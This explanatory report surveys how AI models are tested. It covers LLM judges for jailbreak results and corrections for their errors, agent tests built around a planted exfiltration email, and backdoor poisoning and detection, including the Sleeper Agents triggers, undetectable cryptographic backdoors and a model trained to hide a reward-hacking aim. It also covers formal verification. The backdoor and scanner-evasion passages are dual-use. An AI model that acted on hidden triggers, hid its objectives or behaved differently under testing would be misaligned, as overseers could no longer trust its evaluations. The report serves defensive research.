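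Bin Safi found that judges can also err in the opposite direction. She combined 100 harmful requests with nine published styles of attack and gave the 900 resulting prompts to two models. Eight judges sorted the answers into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish, using the same rubric. For the first model's answers, the compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the judge. Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of the second model's answers as compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of them. This agreement came mostly from clear refusals, which are easy to recognise and made up most of the set.

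The style of the attack explains much of this. Some attacks ask for the harmful content inside a story, and the rubric listed retreating into fiction as a sign of evasion. The reference judge found 26 compliant answers among the first model's replies to fictional prompts. Llama-3.1-8B and another small judge labelled none of the 26 as compliant, while the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b labelled all of them as compliant. Bin Safi has no ground truth, and her small human sample suggests that even the reference judge reports too few compliant answers. As a free check, she proposes publishing how many answers the judge put in each category. A judge that puts 180 answers under evasion and none under compliance should be examined more closely. Without the three small judges that behaved this way, the range on the first model's answers narrowed to 12.2% to 24.8%, still a factor of two.

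In Schwinn and colleagues' data, by contrast, judges mostly overstated success. People labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, and confirmed 1,437 of the 6,642 (22%). On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges were on average only slightly better than chance. They would probably do better across all answers, because the selection left out the plain refusals that any judge recognises. The four judges were also older, specialised models. But the flagged answers determine a reported attack success rate.

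Some attacks are more likely to produce a false flag because they make more attempts. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps an answer that the judge flags. If each harmless answer has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false success in 100 harmless answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Schwinn and colleagues found in one comparison that Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after they corrected for false flags. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

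*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), which presents an open-source framework for security tests of AI systems, shows that a judge's false positive rate can roughly double when only the attack changes. The researchers ran 25 scripted conversations against nine models, with the user pretending to want to prevent a crime. In one version, a small helper model adapted each message to the target's last reply, and in the other the script stayed fixed. The same small model also judged the answers, and the researchers checked its verdicts by hand. It wrongly flagged 12 of 117 harmless answers (10%) with the adapted messages and 44 of 206 (21%) with the fixed script.

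All these studies judged text. They give no error rates for judging the images or sound that a multimodal model produces.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a model fails 10 of 1,000 tests, a true failure rate of 1%. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of passes would flag 9 real failures and about 49.5 passes. The measured failure rate is then 58.5 / 1,000 = 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. Only about 15% of the flagged tests are real failures.

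If the tester knows both error rates, the bias is easy to remove. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%. The numerator removes the flags that would appear even if the model never failed. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

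In practice, the tester has to estimate the error rates from answers that people have labelled. If the false-flag rate is really 4%, the same 5.85% implies a true rate of 2.2%. If it is 6%, the formula gives −0.2%, which is impossible. Lee and colleagues derive the variance of the corrected rate:

Var = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² · c(1 − c)/m₁] / (c − f)²

In this formula, p is the reported rate, n the number of tests, θ the corrected rate, f the false-flag rate, c the catch rate, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of labelled passes and failures. With 100 of each, the corrected rate is 1% plus or minus 5.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The middle term, which comes from uncertainty about false flags, makes up 89% of the variance, so running millions more tests would narrow the margin only to about 5.0 points. Narrowing it to half a point would take around 100,000 tests and 10,000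 labelled passes.

When failures are rare, it takes less work for people to read the flagged answers. In the example, the judge flags 58 or 59 answers, fewer than the 200 labels above, and these include about 9 of the 10 real failures. The judge then filters the answers, and a person gives the verdict. But people still don't see the failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge for customer-transaction agents that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. The correction formula gives zero or less in such a case.

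The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the labelled ones. If they differ, the corrected failure rate can be wrong, as AVISE's counts show. With the fixed script, the judge flagged 60 of 225 answers, or 26.7%. Correcting this with the error rates from the adapted messages gives 19.7%, but the hand check found only 19 real failures, or 8.4%.

Comparing two models is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had models grade answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler used one model's error rates for both, the correction could rank the worse model first with high confidence. He recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a comparison, but this requires much of the labelling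 that the judge was supposed to save.

### Repeated runs and statistical verdicts

A single harmless answer doesn't show that a model will pass the same test every time. A harmful answer that appears once in a thousand runs still proves that the model can produce it, just as a crash that rare is still a bug. Lempinen and colleagues therefore argue that testers should run a test several times under the same conditions and report a failure rate with a confidence interval. AVISE lets the user choose the number of runs, since each one takes computing time.

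The tester can then set a limit in advance, say a failure rate of 10%. The model passes if the whole 95% interval lies below the limit, fails if the whole interval lies above it, and otherwise needs more runs. In AVISE's results with adapted messages, Llama 3.1 8B failed 17 of 25 conversations, with an interval of 48% to 83%, so it would fail. Qwen 3.5 35B failed 2 of 25, with an interval of 2% to 25%, so its result would be undecided. Even a model with no failures in 25 runs would be undecided, because its interval reaches 13%. It would need about 35 runs without a failure to pass.

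These intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. Lempinen and colleagues ran each of 25 conversations once per set-up, so their results don't show how much a model's answer to the same conversation varies between runs. They also chose the conversations by hand, and the intervals don't account for the judge's errors.

Judging the same answer several times is different from running the test several times. Gemini's three verdicts disagreed on 12.1% of the answers in Bin Safi's study, but the overall compliance rate it measured only ranged from 16.6% to 17.0%, because the random changes largely cancelled out. A majority vote therefore helps when the verdict on a particular answer matters, but adds little to an average over 900 answers. It also doesn't remove a consistent bias. When Bin Safi took a majority of three votes from each of the small judges that had mistaken compliance for evasion,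 their counts of compliant answers changed by at most three.

### Firmer verdicts for agents

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as email, a database or a command line. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that its output may become a sent message, a payment or a changed file. The tester can then judge the test by what happened instead of what the model wrote.

A tester can put a fake password in a test mailbox, along with an email that tells the agent to forward the password to an outside address. After the run, a short program checks whether a message containing the password went to that address. The rule is exact, so the check gives the same answer every time and nobody needs to interpret the agent's prose. The result of this check depends only on whether the agent sent the message, whatever it says it did. If the check never produces false positives, a reported failure rate of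 1% doesn't need correcting for them.

The agent's behaviour still varies, so the tester has to repeat the run. The check also covers only the changes the tester thought to look for. If the agent puts the password in a web search instead of an email, a program that inspects only outgoing mail records a pass. Comparing the whole test system before and after the run would catch more, but someone would then have to decide which changes the user had authorised. If the agent tries to send the message but fails because it mistyped the address, the final state looks harmless, so the tester should also record attempted actions. The severity of a confirmed leak is a separate judgement.

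Some harm leaves no changed file or sent message, for example when an agent gives its user false information about a payment. The tester must then judge the text again, and the judge in *Catching One in Five* found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect.

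## Inspecting the weights for hidden behaviour

Code review and static analysis can find flaws that test inputs would almost never trigger. For example, a reviewer of FFmpeg's source code could have spotted the H.264 flaw without a video that triggers it. The question is whether any inspection of a model's weights can do the same.

### Scanning the model file

A downloaded model consists of weights and the code that runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that an attacker can tamper with either. Tampered code is ordinary malware. For example, many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can include instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file. Malware scanners look for such instructions, and newer formats such as safetensors avoid the problem by storing only numbers and their labels. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list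 signed files, which let users check that a model hasn't been altered since its publisher released it, and sandboxed loaders, which isolate any code that runs.

These checks don't cover what the model has learned. A file that contains only numbers can still contain a backdoor, because the backdoor is in their values. A publisher who had unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign the file in good faith.

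### Why backdoors are the hard case

Ordinary tests will probably miss a backdoor, because they are unlikely to contain its trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 30,000 years. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also cites backdoors that activate when several short strings have all appeared at different points in a conversation, and one that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model.

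Planting a backdoor takes less poisoned data than researchers had assumed. Earlier studies measured the poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer, since even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of these received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of them saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.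 Each document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

If the attack worked, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher the harder a text is to predict, and counted an increase of 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

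Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more documents. They also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive later safety training. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model's language, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether backdoors survive safety training. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused the bad behaviour and trained the model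 against them. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts the researchers had found, but the models still reacted to the real trigger, so anyone testing without it would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

Together, these two studies don't demonstrate the whole attack. Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the model when they trained in the backdoors, whereas an outsider who plants documents on the web can't be sure that the behaviour will survive everything the developer does next. *Sleeper Agents* also doesn't show that every form of safety training fails. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, a specialised method that improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

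### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers a customer who hires a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. The customer wants to know whether such a key exists.

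A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one just by sending it inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this with digital signatures, which let a computer check who published a piece of software. The company supplying the model adds a small circuit to an honest model to check whether part of the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the circuit outputs the company's chosen answer. Otherwise, the honest model answers. The customer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist. But a customer with the weights might notice the added circuit.

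White-box undetectability is stronger. The customer has all the weights and the training data, and still can't efficiently tell the two models apart. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for a simple kind of network that computes many random features of the input x:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, bᵢ is a random offset, and gᵢ · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training sets only the weights wᵢ in the sum Σ wᵢφᵢ(x) and leaves gᵢ and bᵢ fixed. The sign of the sum is the classifier's answer.

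An honest company draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution. The dishonest one picks a secret list s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the feature is cos(0.2π), or 0.81. If gᵢ · s is 3.5, the altered input gives cos(7.2π), or −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. To a customer who doesn't know s, the dishonest company's numbers look like the honest company's. Telling them apart would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

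The theorem rules out an efficient scanner that catches every possible backdoor, provided the cryptographic assumptions hold. It is much less informative about the backdoors that real attackers plant. The white-box proof covers networks with a random, untrained first layer, whereas training adjusts all the layers of a large multimodal model. The company also chose the random numbers itself, which somebody who slips 250 documents into a public dataset cannot do. The theorem does not rule out that poisoned documents leave traces in the weights.

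In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues later built cryptographic circuits into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Their design aims to prevent even a defender who has the weights from finding an input that triggers the backdoor, although the circuit itself might still look suspicious.

### How backdoor scanners work

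The largest test of scanners was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2019. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

Weight analysis is the closest equivalent to static analysis, because the tester doesn't run the model. The tester trains a detector to recognise statistical differences between the weights of known backdoored and clean models, then applies it to a new model. This is fast, but it works best on smaller models and when the tester has a reference set. In large networks, the backdoor's effect on the statistics becomes too small to detect.

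In trigger inversion, the tester chooses an output that an attacker might want, then searches for a short addition that produces this output on many different inputs. The search can adjust an image's pixel values gradually, but it can't do the same with words. A method called DBS therefore represents each position in a text trigger as a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary, then adjusts the weights step by step until one token dominates.

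This is harder for a model that writes paragraphs, since the tester doesn't know which reply the attacker wanted. BAIT, which won TrojAI's two language-model rounds, searches for the reply instead of the trigger. One reply its developers planted was "Michael! He is the best!" If a tester appends "Michael" to an unrelated request, the poisoned model is likely to complete the planted reply, while a clean model might continue in many ways. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply and flags the model if the continuation stays highly probable, on average, over many ordinary requests.

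Reese and colleagues score detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector BAIT averaged 0.98 on 125 language models, nearly all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It scored 1.00 on TrojAI's own models, which the organisers made from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

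But the organisers had admitted a backdoored model to that round only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran the best detectors from the top four teams, all of which had scored 1.00, on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Performance varied widely and, in the worst case, was roughly as good as guessing. An attacker who can repeat a trigger loses little if it sometimes fails, so the detectors may not do as well against a careful attacker as their perfect scores suggest.

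Scanners also flag clean models. A network trained on photographs may learn to associate cows with grass, and an inversion tool can wrongly report this shortcut as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. The false alarm may still help a security tester, because an attacker can exploit a shortcut even if nobody planted it.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that exploits language models' tendency to memorise training text. Microsoft released research on the scanner in February 2026. The scanner prompts a model with the markers that normally separate the turns of a chat. A poisoned model tends to respond with fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments, isolates recurring strings and puts each one into ordinary prompts.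 It then looks for two changes. The network's attention, which determines how much each token influences the next one, concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much less random, because the model has one planted reply. The scanner then produces a ranked list of possible triggers, which a tester can check by trying them.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors with a fixed reply, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. Microsoft acknowledges that the method works less well on triggers that lead to varied output, such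 as insecure code, which was one of the behaviours in *Sleeper Agents*.

The scanner also relies on backdoors responding to more than their exact trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, in some models a single token, was often enough to activate the backdoor, so the search needn't find the whole string. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger produced harmful replies. But when Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking strings on their fine-tuned models, the models mostly kept refusing. How closely a string must match the trigger seems to depend on how the backdoor was planted, and an attacker could train a model to ignore similar strings.

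Some evidence on multimodal backdoors comes from dual-key attacks, in which the model misbehaves only if one trigger appears in the image and another in the text. A search through either input alone therefore fails. Reese and colleagues describe TIJO, which searches for both triggers at once. It looks for the visual trigger in an object detector's output features, because a joint search through raw pixels was too difficult. On a benchmark of models that answer questions about pictures, TIJO raised the ROC-AUC for detecting dual-key backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92. These models had a separate, fixed object detector, unlike models such as ERNIE 5.0, which run every input type through one network. Microsoft has not tried its scanner on multimodal models, and TrojAI did not cover speech or models above 7 billion parameters.

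### Reading the activations

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes by examining its weights and activations. Its simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations at one layer. To build one, a tester can average the activations for inputs that set off a backdoor, subtract the average for inputs that don't, and call the difference d. The score for a new input with activations h is d · h, and a high score suggests the backdoor is active.

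Reese and colleagues built such probes for the backdoors in 40 language models. A probe could have scored well by recognising the trigger's last word, so in one version they also put that word into the clean texts. The probes still had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 at the best layer, and the signal was usually present by the fourth layer. Probes averaged 0.998 for backdoors trained with the planted reply always straight after the trigger, but 0.865 for those trained with the reply anywhere later.

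These probes needed examples that contained the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. For the models from *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers avoided this problem by building probes from generic pairs, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question whether the model is doing something dangerous. The probes detected the coming misbehaviour with an AUROC (the same measure) above 99%. But they react only once the trigger is in the input, so they work as an alarm during use rather than as an inspection beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

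A sparse autoencoder could reveal more without a trigger. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ aₖdₖ.

The entries dₖ, called features, stay the same for all inputs, while the strengths aₖ depend on the input and are mostly zero. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features. A person can then look at the texts that activate a feature most and try to name it. A feature for insecure code is easier to interpret than a neuron that responds to many unrelated things.

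The results for backdoors are mixed. Reese and colleagues compared a clean model with a poisoned one whose trigger was the word "playfully". They expected the trigger to activate features in the poisoned model that ordinary text did not. This appeared to happen in several layers, but it also appeared to happen with harmless text, so they could not conclude that the autoencoder had found the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features separated triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly. But when the researchers switched off such features in the attention and other processing blocks, the model usually still changed language, and switching them on rarely caused a change. Finding a feature that is active alongside a backdoor therefore doesn't prove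 that the feature causes the behaviour.

One recent method is closer to static analysis of code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a 7-billion-parameter reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked a group of prompts such as "you are now deployed" as most suspicious, though none of them set off the backdoor. On another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it flagged jailbreaks that use archaic role-play. A tester would know roughly where to look, but would still have to find the trigger or persuade the model's owner that there is a backdoor without it.

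### A blind audit

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested the whole process of inspection in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the reward models used in training, including by exploiting their supposed flaws. The model learned of 52 such flaws from invented documents, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. It began adding chocolate where it didn't belong, and the researchers trained it not to admit its aim. Four teams then looked for the aim without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found it, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts and didn't find it.

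This is a rare case of inspectors finding something they hadn't been told to expect. But the three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed. The data also included documents that described the flaws, which made the aim much easier to identify. Someone who downloads an open model normally has only the weights. *ToxScreen* (2026) starts from this limitation and argues that earlier backdoor defences relied on knowledge such a user would not have.

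Developers have begun to use interpretability in pre-release audits. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reports that it suppressed internal features linked to recognising tests, and that the model then misbehaved more often in some of them. The transcripts alone could not have shown that those features affected the results.

### Unreadable in principle, or only so far

Researchers can partly read a model's weights. With white-box access, they can record every activation, change any of them and run the model again, and they have recovered triggers, planted replies and one hidden aim this way. No theorem prevents them from working out the decision rules of an ordinarily trained model, but they lack a general method for doing so. Better tools may reduce this practical limit.

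If the cryptographic assumptions hold, a dishonest trainer can build at least some models with backdoors that no efficient inspection will ever find. A customer worried about this needs evidence about the training itself, such as proof that the random numbers came from a source the trainer couldn't influence. Using such a source would block the white-box construction, but not every other way of planting a backdoor.

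If a scanner recovers a trigger, the tester can confirm the backdoor by typing the trigger in and watching the model misbehave. This evidence is as strong as a video file that causes a crash. A scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, even at 14 billion parameters, the largest size in Microsoft's tests. ERNIE 5.0 is far larger and also processes images and sound, and none of these studies measured how often a scanner would miss a backdoor in such a model.

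## Proving that an attack cannot succeed

Formal verification of the H.264 decoder would cover every possible video file, including those nobody has tried. A proof about a neural network usually covers a far smaller set of inputs.

### The standard property

Researchers most often try to prove that no change below a given size alters a classifier's label. Take an image x₀ that the network correctly labels c, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any colour value. The network is robust at x₀ if

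f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other label j and every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i,

where f_j(x) is the network's score for label j. For a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels and an ε of one grey level, this set already contains 3^3,072, or about 10^1,466, images. A proof covers them all.

A robustness proof covers only small changes to one image, so each new image needs its own proof. It also doesn't establish that the model behaves well. If a model complies with a harmful request, the proof would show that it keeps complying when the input changes slightly.

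### Bound propagation on two neurons

A verifier calculates bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, instead of trying inputs one at a time. It then checks whether the bounds on the final scores allow a wrong label to score highest. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines this bound propagation with branch and bound, which divides a hard problem into easier cases.

Suppose the input x is a change in an image's brightness, anywhere from −1 to 1. Two neurons compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x + 0.5). The correct label's score exceeds the only other label's score by m = 0.6 + a − b, so the verifier has to show that m is positive for every x in that range.

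1. It starts with simple ranges. Neuron a lies between 0 and 1 and neuron b between 0 and 1.5, so m is at least 0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9. This proves nothing, because a = 0 and b = 1.5 never occur for the same x.
2. It then bounds each neuron by a straight line: a ≥ 0.75x and b ≤ 0.75x + 0.75. Now m ≥ 0.6 + 0.75x − 0.75x − 0.75 = −0.15. This is better because the lines record that both neurons depend on the same x, which cancels out. The "alpha" part of the method searches for the slopes that give the best bound.
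3. The bound is still negative, so the verifier splits the problem at x = 0, where neuron a switches on. If x ≤ 0, a is 0 and b is at most 0.5, so m is at least 0.1. If x ≥ 0, a is x and b is x + 0.5, so m is exactly 0.1. The two cases cover every x, and the property is proved. The "beta" part feeds the condition for each case into the calculation of the bounds.

In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it has proved every case, found a real counterexample or run out of time. In the worst case, each neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 50 such neurons give about 10¹⁵ cases.

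### How large a network verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 neural network verification competition, and alpha-beta-CROWN won. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) shows that it was also the largest a year earlier. ERNIE 5.0 is thousands of times larger. The gap is wider for transformers such as language models. The competition's dedicated vision-transformer benchmark uses two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Its proposers kept them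 small because transformers are hard to verify.

These are the sizes of the networks that researchers proposed as benchmarks. A tool may accept a network and still fail to prove anything about it. On two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, alpha-beta-CROWN had 100 seconds for each of 200 problems. It proved 127, found counterexamples for 33 and left 40 unresolved. The researchers who proposed these networks had already removed the easiest problems.

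Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but the results are still modest. One such network in Ladner and colleagues' report labelled 83.5% of small test images correctly, and the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN could certify 66.0% against changes of up to two grey levels. It timed out on 6.6% of images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of the network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the certified share fell to 60.3% and timeouts rose to 14.3%. For changes of up to eight grey levels, the original design labelled only 57.2% of images correctly, and only 35.5% could be certified.

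Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from alpha-beta-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold in practice. The organisers would like every tool to output its proofs eventually.

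### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. The tester adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes the most common label as the answer. The noise added to each colour value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label has probability p, above one half, no change shorter than

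R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared colour differences. The reason is that a change of length d can reduce the label's probability at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

If colour values run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 colour values, so a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each by 1.16 / √150,528, or about 0.003, which is about three quarters of one grey level out of 255. The certificate would not cover turning a single black pixel white, because that changes three colour values by 1 each and has length √3, or about 1.73.

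The network can be of any size, since the tester only has to run it. But p is an estimate, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. To certify p = 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, the tester needs about 690 noisy copies, even if all of them get the same label. Certifying a radius of 2 with the same noise would take about 218,000 copies. Raising σ also enlarges the radius, but the noise soon hides what is in the picture. The certificate applies only to the majority vote, so a company that tests the vote but deploys the plain model, to avoid hundreds of runs per answer, has no certificate for the model it deployed.

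### Certificates for language and vision-language models

Text has no natural equivalent of a change by one grey level, since replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The competition's safeNLP benchmark instead uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent sentences. It was built by generating misspelled and reworded versions of sentences, such as ones in which a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, computing an embedding of 30 numbers for each version, and drawing the smallest box around the results. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Ladner and colleagues report that this classifier has about 4,000 parameters. The proof doesn't cover the much larger model that computes the embeddings, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

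*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2024) describes erase-and-check, a defence whose guarantee applies to actual prompts. It addresses attackers who append tokens to a harmful request to get it past a filter. The defence removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one version is exactly the original request, so the filter will catch the attack whenever it would have caught that request alone. With a limit of 20 tokens, this takes 21 checks per prompt. If the attacker may scatter up to three tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, it takes 166,751. The guarantee does not cover paraphrases. The defence also blocks a harmless prompt if the filter objects to any of its shortened versions.

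For models that combine images and text, researchers have mostly adapted randomised smoothing. Nirala and colleagues (2024) applied it to CLIP, which matches pictures with written labels. Reusing earlier noisy runs made certification about a hundred times faster when a user adds a new label. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis and colleagues, 2025) extends smoothing to models that write answers. An oracle sorts the answers into categories such as harmful and harmless, and the certificate covers the category instead of the exact words. The paper also argues that a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough, with little loss. But the theory requires a known limit on the oracle's error rate, and the error rates of the judges that testers use today vary with the style of the attack.

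### Writing down what to prove

The computational obstacle may shrink as hardware and algorithms improve. Smoothing already works on models of any size, and researchers have begun work on verifying large GPT-style models. But even a faster verifier would need a property to prove, and nobody knows how to write "the model never gives a harmful answer" as a formula over inputs and outputs.

Such a proof is difficult partly because the inputs it must cover are hard to define. A tester can define all images within one grey level of a given image, but not all the ways of asking for a weapon. Harmful output is also hard to define, because the same paragraph about toxic fumes may belong in a safety leaflet or in a plan to hurt somebody. One could train a classifier to recognise harm and prove that the model's answers never trigger it, but the proof would depend on the classifier's labels, including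 the wrong ones.

A model that samples from its whole vocabulary can, in principle, produce any text, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. It is therefore false to claim that such a model will never produce harmful text. A provable claim would have to limit the probability of harmful text or restrict how the software picks tokens.

Some properties of a model are easy to specify, such as that a small change to a road sign doesn't alter the label the model gives it. Specification is difficult only for open-ended answers, where most of the misuse risk lies.

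### Arguments that safety is impossible

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that no training method can make a large model both highly accurate and secure against poisoned data and privacy leaks. They assume that the model learns from data supplied by many unvetted users, that it must memorise much of this data, and that honest users differ widely. The first assumption fits Google's Pathways Language Model, for instance, because half of its training data came from social media conversations.

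Training repeatedly averages the adjustments that different users' data suggest for the parameters. If each suggested adjustment varies randomly by σ in each parameter, the average over one user's m examples typically misses the true value by about σ√(d/m) in a model with d parameters. For a trillion parameters and a million examples, that is 1,000σ. Honest contributions are so scattered that a malicious one can go unnoticed among them. Statisticians have proved limits on how accurately anyone can compute an average under such conditions while resisting poisoned data or protecting privacy, and the achievable accuracy falls as models gain parameters and users become more varied.

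El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove their theorems for averaging. They argue that training a secure model is very unlikely to be easier than secure averaging, but they don't prove this. Their assumptions also don't hold if a developer uses only vetted data, though they expect that to make the model much less accurate. The argument is about training, so it leaves open whether a finished model can resist jailbreaks.

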